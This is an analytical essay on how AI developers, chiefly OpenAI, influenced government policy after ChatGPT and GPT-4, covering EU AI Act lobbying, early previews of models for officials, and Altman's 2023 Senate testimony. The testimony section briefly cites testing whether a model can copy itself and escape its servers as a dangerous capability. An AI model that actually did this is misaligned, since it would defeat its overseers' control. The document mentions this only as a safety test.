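# How AI developers shaped the government response to ChatGPT and GPT-4

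## ChatGPT and GPT-4 as a test of how governments respond

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released to the public on 30 November 2022. It answers typed questions in ordinary language using a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a text. OpenAI (2022) described the release as a research preview, made it free, and asked for feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model that takes images as well as text. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, reported that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%.

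Governments were working on AI before either release. The European Commission, for one, had proposed its AI Act, a law that sorts AI systems by level of risk, in April 2021. But the year after ChatGPT brought a run of actions aimed at systems of its kind, some of them from heads of government:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 31 March 2023: Italy bans ChatGPT over data privacy, and lifts the ban on 28 April.
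- 16 May 2023: A US Senate subcommittee hears Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on rules for AI.
- 14 June 2023: The European Parliament adopts its position on the AI Act, with new duties for makers of large general-purpose models.
- 13 July 2023: China's internet regulator publishes interim rules for generative AI services.
- 21 July 2023: Seven AI companies make eight unenforceable pledges to the White House, the "voluntary commitments".
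- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- 8 December 2023: EU negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act.

Some of what governments did about AI in those months plainly had causes other than the events in the first two lines. A chronology of 2023 in The Republic of Agora (2024) has entries from the same winter on export controls for chip-making equipment and on an American declaration about military uses of AI, neither of which has any obvious connection with a chatbot.

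### Why planners want a natural experiment

The Italian ban is an example of what researchers hope to get from such a list. *Beyond Code* (2025) used the four weeks when people in Italy could not use ChatGPT to estimate how access to it affects software developers. Developers in France and Portugal kept their access, so their work was used to estimate how the Italians would have done without the ban. This is a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that can be used like an experiment because it separates cases almost as if by chance.

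People who plan for a future breakthrough in AI would like to use the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 as a similar test, of governments rather than developers. Many of them expect a "warning shot", an event that makes a latent danger from AI suddenly feel real. They want to know how long governments pay attention in the months after such an event, whether ministries seek new laws or settle for promises, and whose drafts they use. *The AI Safety community*, an essay on preparing for such events, argues that proposals, coalitions and channels to decision-makers must exist beforehand, and that better messaging afterwards will not be enough. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* says that the policies adopted after a crisis are often those that are ready and look easy.

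ChatGPT is the obvious place to look for evidence on advice like this. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that policy organisations worried about frontier AI (general-purpose models at or beyond the capability of the best existing ones) saw an opening after ChatGPT and worked hard to use it, but that two years on it looked too small for what they had wanted. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht also complains that groups now waiting for the next shock often define it so vaguely that they prepare badly for it.

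Researchers in other fields have treated ChatGPT's release as a natural experiment with some success. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested whether the chatbot's vocabulary passes into human speech. For each of several words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", they built an artificial comparison from words that it neither favours nor avoids and whose use had followed the same trend over the previous six years. In unscripted science and technology podcasts, "delve" was used about 44% more often than its comparison between 13 and 18 months after the release. The researchers also repeated the analysis with false release dates. For the 28 dates early enough to rule out any influence from ChatGPT, the overused words showed practically no change in trend.

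The nearest equivalent for officials is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which surveyed 524 local elected officials in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Its design is weaker than the podcast study's because it has no comparison group of officials unaffected by the release. Anyone who studies national governments has the same difficulty. Researchers could compare Italy with France, but news of ChatGPT reached every capital at about the same time, so they can often compare a government only with its own past.

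### The terms, with an earthquake and some scooters

The *treatment* is the event whose effect someone wants to measure, in this case the release of a model. The term can refer to an earthquake as well as a dose of aspirin. A treatment's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so every method depends on finding a good substitute for it.

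Suppose an earthquake brings down several houses in one town, and within a year the council adopts a stricter building code. In another town, a company puts a thousand rental scooters on the streets, and within a year the council adopts a scooter ordinance that the company helped to write in part. Both councils acted after a sudden event, and their timelines would look much the same.

An event is *exogenous* when its causes are unrelated to the outcome under study. The slipping of a fault has nothing to do with a council's views on masonry. The scooter launch is harder to classify, because a friendly council may have led the company to choose that town and that month. Whether an event is exogenous therefore depends on the outcome being studied. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks, calls ChatGPT's release "plausibly exogenous" because decisions at OpenAI lay outside the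 banking sector. That is reasonable for bank productivity, but it does not settle whether the release was exogenous to AI policy, which OpenAI had good reason to care about. *Natural Experiments* (Titiunik 2020) follows the economist Angus Deaton in noting that an event can be external, meaning that something outside the system determines it, without being exogenous. It also warns that chance does not guarantee comparability, though researchers who describe an event as "as if random" tend to assume that it does.

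*Anticipation* is a change in behaviour before the treatment because people know it is coming. Shoppers who hear that a new phone is due next month stop buying the old one, so sales in the weeks before the launch understate normal demand. In the first town, nobody prepared for the earthquake because nobody knew it was coming. In the second, the company may have shown the council its plans in the spring, in which case the "before" period already includes some of the council's response.

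Yakura and colleagues state that their method assumes no anticipation, which is a safe assumption for people talking on podcasts. ChatGPT's reception seems to have surprised even its makers. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) reproduces a press account in which OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use the chatbot in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the launch as a "carefully staged" media event, but the betting pool is more concrete evidence about 30 November itself and is hard to reconcile with careful staging. The assumption is less safe for GPT-4, which Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, called "much anticipated" on the day it came out. It is also less safe for officials, because OpenAI was already meeting some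 of them in 2022.

A *confounder* is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Hot weather increases both ice cream sales and swimming, so drownings rise with ice cream sales although neither causes the other. In the scooter town, an influx of young commuters might both attract the company and lead the council to rewrite its street rules, which it would then have done without the company. In 1996 Copenhagen divided itself into fifteen districts and gave four of them their own local administrations. Titiunik imagines that officials from high-crime areas had pushed harder to be among the four. A simple comparison of districts would then attribute differences caused by crime to the new administrations. For ChatGPT, the obvious candidate is the general advance of AI research, which made the product possible and could also have worried governments directly.

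A *mediator* is a step through which a treatment produces its effect. If a pill lowers blood pressure by relaxing the blood vessels, the relaxing is the mediator. After the earthquake, the mediator might be photographs of a collapsed school. After the scooters arrive, it might be complaints about blocked pavements, or lobbying by the company once it has a fleet to protect. Mediators also arise in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026), which treats ChatGPT's release as an unexpected shock but notes that instructors have since changed their policies and grade structures, and that such changes may alter the effect it measures.

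Much of the dispute about the companies is over whether ChatGPT's success caused their lobbying. If it did, the lobbying was part of the release's effect, and a planner should expect something like it next time. If the companies would have lobbied anyway, their lobbying was a separate influence that happened to occur in the same months.

A *bundled treatment* is a set of causes that arrive together, so that their effects cannot be told apart. Someone who starts a new drug, a diet and a gym membership in the same week can't tell which of them helped. The second survey of local officials has the same problem. By the time the officials responded in May and June 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both been released and, depending on the day they answered, Altman had also appeared in the Senate. Any of these events could have contributed to a change in their opinions since 2022.

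### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon, who studied the US federal government, coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for the push that a problem often needs before officials attend to it. In *After Disaster*, Birkland narrowed the idea so that researchers could measure it, and developed it by studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives his definition of a potential focusing event. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of harm. The harm affects, or could affect, a particular area or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time.

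The word "potential" matters because nobody can tell in advance how much an event will change policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings repeatedly seize attention but do not often change the law.

ChatGPT fits this definition only in part. It was sudden and suggested future harms, but it destroyed nothing, and the harms people feared were spread across whole societies. The condition about simultaneous knowledge is hard for a product to meet, since its maker always knows first and can choose whom to tell. DeLeo and colleagues apply the classic definition strictly, concluding that even COVID-19 fails it, partly because experts had expected a pandemic. They also point out that calling an event unforeseeable has political uses because it moves the blame from people to chance, and describing ChatGPT that way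 could do the same.

Other scholars apply the concept more loosely and do find changes in policy. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that Britain shifted its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis after the releases. No accident had occurred, so the shift must have owed much to how people framed the danger.

Kingdon's other idea is the *policy window*. He described policymaking as three mostly separate streams: problems that compete for attention, proposals that specialists refine over years, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups. Occasionally the three come together, and a window briefly opens for major change. By then it is too late to invent a solution. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, quotes Kingdon's remark that "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions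 at hand". Kingdon compared these advocates to surfers waiting for a big wave. Cairney adds that in smaller political systems they can be more like Poseidon, who moves the sea.

An AI developer does not fit neatly into either role because it can create an opportunity for policy change by releasing a model, then use that opportunity to put forward its own proposals. In *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) think Kingdon's scheme needs a fourth stream, for technology, to account for this. They treat ChatGPT's launch as a focusing event that further concentrated power in the large technology companies.

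The companies know at least the theory's vocabulary. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), announced the company's support for four California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and pointed Congress to OpenAI's own blueprint for federal rules. Lehane described the occasion as a jump in AI capabilities, of which OpenAI's new model Astra was one sign. This was nearly four years after ChatGPT, so it is no evidence about 2023, but it shows that one company can supply both the event and the proposals.

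If the companies caused only the shock and not the reaction to it, the timeline shows how governments behave when AI suddenly improves, and planners can apply its lessons to the next breakthrough with some confidence. If the companies also shaped the reaction, the timeline shows how governments behave when the developer is proposing rules to them. They might then respond quite differently to a breakthrough at a secretive company, or in a state laboratory that asks nobody for rules. The companies' influence may also have varied from one event to another. OpenAI's part in the White House commitments, which it signed, was hardly the same as its part in the Italian ban, which cut off its own users.

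## What OpenAI told governments before the releases

OpenAI began talking to the European Union about the AI Act five months before it released ChatGPT. Three of its employees met European Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes this as the first such meeting. Time, which published the article, obtained the Commission's record of the meeting through freedom of information requests.

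OpenAI had a reason to come that month. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and it defines risk mostly by use, with an annex listing high-risk uses such as recruitment and the assessment of students. Anyone who provides a system for a listed use must document it, arrange for human oversight, and put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A language model fits this scheme badly, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. The Commission's draft of April 2021 had no rules for such "general-purpose" systems. On 13 May 2022 France, then chairing the member governments' negotiations in the Council of the EU, proposed to include them. That date comes from BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, a statement by software companies' trade associations.

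According to the Commission's record, OpenAI's staff worried that general-purpose systems would be classed as high-risk, and that more systems would fall into that category by default. An anonymous Commission source told Perrigo that officials got the impression that OpenAI, like the other big technology firms, feared "overregulation". The source also complained that OpenAI had not told them what good regulation would look like.

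In September, OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper to officials at the Commission and the Council. When Perrigo published the paper the following June, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that EU policymakers had asked for the company's views. This is plausible, since the staff at the earlier June meeting had asked how they could help, and officials who write rules for a new technology do ask its makers for advice. But OpenAI still chose what to ask for, and most of its requests would have narrowed its duties or its customers'.

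### The requests

OpenAI's main concern was the French text on general-purpose systems. Under Article 4c of that draft, a provider could avoid the new duties by ruling out every high-risk use in the system's instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would penalize companies for checking for misuse. It regularly reviewed how people might misuse GPT-3, the language model it was then selling, so it would always have such reasons and lose the exemption, while a company that deliberately avoided such reviews would keep it.

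That is a fair criticism of the drafting, but OpenAI's replacement did much more than fix it. OpenAI wanted to delete the misuse condition and exempt any provider that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse, and took "reasonable" measures against it. OpenAI said it was already doing these things, so GPT-3 would probably have stayed outside the new rules. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, read the paper for Perrigo and took its message to be "trust us to self-regulate".

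The European Parliament was meanwhile preparing its own version of the Act. In an April 2022 draft, its two lead committees added to the high-risk list systems that generate text people would mistake for authentic human writing, or convincing fake audio and video of real people. OpenAI feared that this would classify GPT-3 and its image generator DALL-E as high-risk in their entirety, since both could in theory produce such content. It suggested dropping the entry and relying on a different article of the Act, which required disclosure that content was artificial. It proposed that providers could meet this requirement by watermarking their systems' output or keeping the ability to recognise it afterwards.

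OpenAI also wanted to be able to update systems quickly. The draft required a new conformity assessment after every "substantial modification", meaning a change affecting a system's compliance or intended purpose. The white paper gives the example of hate speech, which changes with new social movements and may require a provider to adjust its filters at short notice. OpenAI proposed to exempt changes made for safety, provided that nobody could reasonably expect them to harm health, safety or fundamental rights. If a change did cause harm, the provider would undo it and go through a new assessment before trying again. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that the rule might not apply to it as a maker of general-purpose systems. The rule would apply to high-risk products built on its models.

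OpenAI wanted the list of high-risk uses in education and employment to cover only systems with a material impact on someone's education or job prospects. It gave two examples of lower-impact uses that the list might include. One customer used GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions, which might count as "advertising vacancies", and a teacher who used it to draft exam questions might be "assessing students". In both cases a person reviewed the result. OpenAI offered replacement wording for both entries that kept screening applicants and grading students as high-risk uses.

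Finally, OpenAI asked that regulators be able to add uses to the list or remove them quickly. The Czech government, which had taken over the Council's chair from France, proposed on 15 July 2022 that the Commission be allowed to delete uses as well as add them, and OpenAI welcomed the proposal.

### What became of them

The position that the Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 no longer included the amendment on human-seeming content or the earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Leufer told Perrigo that a new exemption for systems that merely help a person decide "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

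The Parliament still had to negotiate this text with the Council, although Perrigo called it final. The table compares OpenAI's requests with the law the two adopted, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | The Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose systems whose providers forbid high-risk uses, assess misuse and act against it | No such exemption; general-purpose models are not high-risk by default, but their makers have separate duties |
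| Do not treat systems as high-risk because their output can pass for human work; rely on disclosure | No high-risk status on this ground; providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in machine-readable form |
| Require no new assessment after safety updates | No general exemption for safety updates; changes that the provider planned for in the first assessment do not count as substantial |
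| In education and employment, cover only uses with a material impact on a person's opportunities | Both areas stay on the list; a system escapes if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions, unless it profiles people |
| Let the Commission add uses to the list and remove them quickly | The Commission can do both, under conditions |

The Act departs furthest from the white paper on general-purpose models. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, explain that the Act has one class for such models and a narrower class for the most capable of them. Makers in both classes must, among other things, document their models and inform the companies that build on them. Those in the narrower class must also test for serious risks and reduce them. These duties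 apply regardless of which uses a maker forbids. OpenAI therefore avoided the high-risk label but became subject to obligations that were not in any draft when it wrote the white paper.

CEE Legal Matters reports that some providers of general-purpose systems still try to avoid the high-risk rules by prohibiting high-risk uses in their terms, without clear guidance on whether regulators will accept such restrictions.

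### Whether OpenAI changed the law

"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, an association of campaign groups, told Perrigo. The text does more or less match OpenAI's requests on several points, but it would also match if the drafters had already intended to write it that way or if others had asked for the same things.

The exemption for systems that merely assist a decision is the clearest case, because its history began before the white paper. In June 2022 the Czech government, which was about to take the Council's chair, used the Council of the EU's *AIA CZ Options Paper* (2022) to ask other governments whether to define the listed uses more precisely so that they would not cover too much. By July its draft had a filter. A listed system would count as high-risk only if its output took effect without human review or was more than an accessory to a human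 decision, according to Biometric Update's *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act, delist biometric categorization as high-risk*. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, traced the filter to doubts among member states and to a classification scheme from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. OpenAI sent its white paper about two months later. The company had evidently read the July draft, since it praised another part of it, and its examples of a person reviewing a job description or an exam question fit the filter well. On this exemption, the Czech government may have influenced OpenAI more than OpenAI influenced it.

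OpenAI met the Commission in June, before the July draft, so it could in principle have suggested the idea then. But the Commission was not writing the Council's draft, and Perrigo's source remembered no proposals.

The order of events is less clear for general-purpose systems. The French text had applied some of the high-risk requirements to them directly. Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022) records that in September 2022 the Czechs proposed leaving the matter to later rules, which the Commission would write after an impact assessment. National delegations discussed that draft on 22 September. OpenAI's white paper is from the same month and refers only to the June and July texts, so the company probably wrote it without seeing the softer version. The paper therefore had little time to cause the change.

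Many others made similar arguments. Google and Microsoft had argued that the burden should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, not those that build general-purpose systems. BSA and its allies, including business groups from France, Lithuania, Greece and the Czech Republic, published their joint statement on 27 September. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, said that broad regulation of general-purpose AI contradicted the logic of a risk-based law. In October the US government also objected. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes it as calling the proposed risk-management duties very burdensome and in some cases impossible, partly because suppliers may not see what customers do with their systems.

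If OpenAI had sent nothing, the Council would still have heard much the same case from many people with longer-standing contacts in Brussels. This weakens the claim that OpenAI changed the text, but not the claim that industry did. A planner may care more about industry's influence, since the next developer to surprise the world will probably also have allies with overlapping interests.

Chander's remark best fits the amendment on human-seeming content, but it's hard to show that the white paper affected that amendment's outcome. The amendment was the Parliament's, and the recipients Perrigo names are Commission and Council officials. OpenAI may well have made the same argument to members of the Parliament, but the documents Perrigo obtained came from the Commission and would not necessarily show it.

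I think OpenAI's request for an exemption for safety updates is more informative than any of its successes, because it was the request closest to the company's own way of working. Under what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", it releases a system with tight restrictions, watches how people use it, and adjusts. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the text that the member states settled on that November, has no exemption for safety updates. It excuses only changes that the provider of a continuously learning system had specified in advance. The 2024 law is similar. So OpenAI did well on requests that much of the industry shared, but badly on the one that mattered most to it in particular. That is roughly what one would expect if it had joined a successful coalition without leading it. But one failed request is weak evidence,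 and a company can affect a law through conversations that leave no trace in the wording.

All of this happened before ChatGPT. The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the Council's text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before the release, and sent it to ministers for their meeting on 6 December. The industry had largely succeeded on general-purpose systems by then, but the shock of ChatGPT's release undid part of that success. In 2023 the Parliament wrote specific duties for "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. These duties were firmer than those the Council had been ready to impose. The law blog Inside Privacy called them perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the separate category.

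### Who saw GPT-4 early

In Washington, OpenAI preferred to demonstrate its technology. When it released DALL-E in 2021, it sent its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to show lawmakers the image generator, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). In January 2023, Altman spoke at an off-the-record breakfast for members of Congress, organised by the Aspen Institute, a think tank. He answered questions and previewed GPT-4, which he said had better security features. The model came out about two months later.

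The newspaper does not report who was in the room, whether Altman gave a release date, or whether he demonstrated the model or only described it. Lawmakers would have learned little from hearing that a better and safer model was coming, but watching GPT-4 pass an exam would have shown them something the public did not know.

Reporting from the time doesn't fill the gap. *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman visits Washington to meet lawmakers* (Albergotti, 2023) covered Altman's meetings that January for the news site Semafor. People familiar with the meetings said Altman explained what ChatGPT could and could not do, and told policymakers that OpenAI was on the path to "artificial general intelligence", a machine with roughly human abilities. The article doesn't mention GPT-4. Altman told members of Congress about the model in private while playing it down in public. When asked about it at an event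 in San Francisco the same month, he called the rumours "a ridiculous thing" (Fortune, 2023).

Iceland had a much closer look at GPT-4 before its release. Its president and several ministers met Altman on a visit to the United States in the spring of 2022. MIT News' *President Guðni Thorlacius Jóhannesson of Iceland visits MIT* describes another stop on such a visit, where the delegation was interested in AI and the Icelandic language. Icelanders fear that their language will decline if computers and phones only work well in English. The 2022 visit led to a partnership with OpenAI, which the Government of Iceland announced in *Head start for Icelandic* (2023) on the day GPT-4 was released. By then, 40 volunteers had spent some weeks training GPT-4 to answer better in Icelandic.

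The testers worked for Miðeind, a language technology company. According to OpenAI's *Government of Iceland*, a tester gave the model a prompt, received four answers, chose the best, and edited it into an ideal one. OpenAI then used the results for further training. Anyone who does this for weeks learns a model's strengths and faults rather well, but the testers were volunteers at a private company, and the government's purpose was to preserve Icelandic. Neither account mentions any discussion of how to regulate the model. Iceland is outside the EU and had no vote on the AI Act.

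Public accounts describe only these two previews for officials, and they differ too much to generalise from safely. Nothing published shows that OpenAI gave the European Commission, the British government or anyone in Beijing an early look at GPT-4. The Commission's record of a meeting on 31 March 2023, the day Italy banned ChatGPT, describes a demonstration of the chatbot's safety features, but GPT-4 had already been out for more than two weeks. The lack of published evidence isn't strong evidence that there were no other previews, because the Aspen breakfast was off the record and the Times described it only in June, in a long article about something else.

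*GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT—but OpenAI won't say why* (2023) reports that OpenAI also shared early versions with business partners, and that Microsoft confirmed on release day that it had built its Bing chatbot on one. Some officials may therefore have used GPT-4 through Bing in February without knowing it.

The white paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022 contained no hint of GPT-4. OpenAI spent eight months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, so the model existed in some form by that summer. The paper discusses GPT-3, DALL-E and Codex, a system that writes computer code. In it, OpenAI stated that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, at a time when the company was already testing a far stronger successor. OpenAI may not have been concealing GPT-4, since companies seldom describe unreleased products to regulators and its arguments concerned general-purpose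 systems as a class. But the officials were weighing those arguments with an outdated idea of what the systems could do.

### ChatGPT had no such notice

People at OpenAI expected little from ChatGPT. In *Reflections*, an essay written just over two years after the launch, Altman remembers the company in 2022 as a quiet research lab working on something called "Chat With GPT-3.5". Its staff had noticed that software developers enjoyed talking to the model on a test page, and thought a demo built around this would show people something about the future and help improve the models. Altman writes that OpenAI had always expected an AI revolution to begin at some point and was surprised that ChatGPT's launch set it off.

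Others at the company gave similar accounts much closer to the release. In Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (MIT Technology Review), the OpenAI scientist Liam Fedus said the company had not wanted to oversell the chatbot as a fundamental advance. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, described it as a more polished version of a two-year-old technology. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes in February 2023 that none of them had been "that enamored" of it. Willison (2025) quotes Brockman's remark and adds that the company nearly did not release ChatGPT.

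Founders like to tell stories about accidental hits, and a company accused of recklessness has another reason to say it didn't expect the reaction. Some evidence avoids this problem. Altman's announcement on launch day, which Willison also reproduces, called ChatGPT an early demo with many limitations and "very much a research release". According to the press account Willison had quoted earlier, many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch.

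OpenAI's board did not know either. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said in a podcast interview that the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). Toner is not a neutral source, because she helped to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and accuses him of having lied to the board. But she repeated the claim in court in May 2026, when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Toner cites the episode as an example of Altman withholding information, though it is equally consistent with managers thinking a small demo was not worth mentioning. Either way, a company that had not told its own directors is unlikely to have briefed ministries, and no known record suggests that it did.

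Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. The technology was less new to them, because governments had been negotiating over general-purpose AI since May 2022, and OpenAI had explained to officials that September what GPT-3 could do and how people might misuse it. But nobody in Brussels foresaw that a hundred million people would want to talk to such a system. OpenAI did not know this either, so it could not have warned them.

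OpenAI did know that GPT-4 was important, and so did much of the public. Fortune reported that people who followed AI had known for at least a year before the release that a model of that name was coming, although they speculated wildly about what it would be. The weeks between January and mid-March 2023 are therefore a poor baseline for measuring the model's effect on governments.

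## Altman's Senate testimony and meetings in Washington

Altman visited Washington regularly in the first half of 2023. By early June he had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, according to The New York Times, and with Vice President Kamala Harris and cabinet members. He demonstrated ChatGPT to more than 20 lawmakers over breakfast in the Capitol. In March he met Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, at OpenAI's offices and told him that AI could devastate the labour market and cut the working week from five days to one.

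OpenAI's policy team had only five experts, and Altman did much of the work himself. Anna Makanju, who led the team, said he tried to accept as many such meetings as possible. He had help from Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said he and Altman commented on drafts of each other's memos and blog posts.

Altman's busiest two days were 15 and 16 May. On the first evening, Lieu and Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, hosted a dinner for him with 60 members of the House. He answered questions and demonstrated ChatGPT for two and a half hours, asking it for a bill to name a post office after Lieu and then a speech for Johnson to introduce it. The next morning he testified in the Senate for three hours. He then briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee on AI's security risks, and in the evening he spoke to more than a dozen senators at a dinner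 hosted by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat.

Altman testified willingly, whereas in earlier years it had taken threats of subpoenas to get the heads of Meta, Amazon and Google to appear before Congress. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Senate hearing, called Altman's attitude "so refreshing". Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the panel, thought it was too early to be "too laudatory" of OpenAI.

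Some of the senators who questioned Altman in public had already talked to him in private. In *Transcript*, a rush transcript published by Hendrix (2023), Blumenthal thanked Altman and a witness from IBM for meeting senators privately and "helping to guide what we're going to do". Cory Booker of New Jersey also mentioned earlier conversations with Altman. Altman's testimony is therefore only the part of what he told Congress that anyone can check.

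### What Altman proposed

The hearing took place before the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Altman appeared with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI. Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written for him.

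Altman set out his main recommendations beforehand in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023). He suggested that the government consider licensing or registration for anyone who develops and releases models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities", but did not mention a new agency. Developers would have their models tested inside and outside the company before release, and would publish the results. Experts from many organisations would write and update the safety standards, and governments would look into international oversight.

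He was more specific when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), gives Altman's answer as three proposals:

1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". It could take the licence away, and it would make sure that developers complied with safety standards.
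2. The safety standards would centre on tests for dangerous capabilities, and a model would have to pass specific tests before its developer could deploy it. As an example, Altman mentioned checking whether a model can copy itself and escape from the computers it runs on.
3. Independent experts, working for neither the company nor the agency, would audit models against those standards.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the threshold would lie. Altman said the easiest measure was the computing power that goes into a model, but that he would prefer to define the threshold by what a model can do. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named the ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour and to help create new biological agents. Start-ups, independent researchers and open-source developers working below the threshold would face lighter rules.

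The licence would not have applied to anything OpenAI was selling. When Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked how such a scheme could work, Altman replied that it was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence, not for "what these models are capable of today". OpenAI had made a similar argument about GPT-3 in Brussels. The company asked for very different laws in the two places, but in both, the strictest rules would not have applied to its current products.

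Kennedy asked Altman to send him details of the tests, and later put the request in writing. Altman replied on 22 June in *Questions for the Record* (2023). He enclosed the GPT-4 system card, which is OpenAI's published report on the model's risks, and described how the company decides whether to release a model. A safety board reviews models that are likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. OpenAI sometimes sets a numerical target, such as the share of outputs in a risky category that the model must refuse, and sometimes judges that its understanding of the risks has "converged" to a stable point.

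Kennedy had asked for a list of tests that a model must pass, but this was not such a list. OpenAI evidently had no fixed set of pass-or-fail tests of the kind that Altman wanted the government to impose. His proposal could still be sincere, since a law can demand more than companies already do, and Altman wrote that several laboratories were still developing standard tests. But senators lacked the technical content they needed to turn his second proposal into a bill. Altman also said that it was an open question how to define the models that would need a licence and how to avoid burdening small firms. He suggested that companies could make voluntary commitments in the meantime, and seven of them did so a month later.

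### Whose ideas they were

The hearing record shows that the proposals for an independent agency, licensing and safety standards came from Altman and others. The New York Times credited them to Altman.

| Idea | Who raised it at the hearing | How others responded |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for models above a threshold | Altman, in his opening statement | Lindsey Graham and Marcus agreed; Montgomery said "potentially", for some tools |
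| A new federal agency | Marcus, answering Dick Durbin | Graham and Altman agreed; Montgomery preferred to build on existing regulators |
| Tests for specific dangerous capabilities | Altman | Marcus wanted a broader safety review, like the one for new drugs |
| Labels like those on food packaging | Blumenthal | Altman and Marcus agreed |
| Scrutiny of models by outsiders | Blumenthal, followed by Altman and Marcus | No witness objected |
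| Rules for risky uses of AI, not for the technology itself | Montgomery | Hirono doubted that this would be enough |
| A federal right to sue AI companies | Hawley | Altman thought people could already sue; Marcus thought lawsuits were too slow |

The proposal for a new agency is the clearest case of Altman adopting an idea from others. Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, asked Marcus which existing agency could deal with AI, and Marcus said the country probably needed a new organisation at cabinet level. Graham, a South Carolina Republican, then compared AI to nuclear reactors, which cannot be built without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked Altman whether AI tools should need one too. "We've been calling for this," Altman replied. Graham asked whether an agency should issue the licences, and Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about that. He put an agency at the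 top of his list for Kennedy only after these exchanges. Some senators had wanted one for longer, and Peter Welch of Vermont reminded the witnesses that he and Senator Michael Bennet had introduced bills for a digital commission the year before.

Altman was the first person at the hearing to mention licensing, but congressional staff had already heard of it. In April, Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of a network of policy groups, and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. Politico revealed the email in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation from October 2023. Altman had come to the idea independently, and he added the endorsement of the company that had made ChatGPT. This clearly impressed the senators. Durbin said he could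 not recall large corporations ever coming before them to "plead with us to regulate them".

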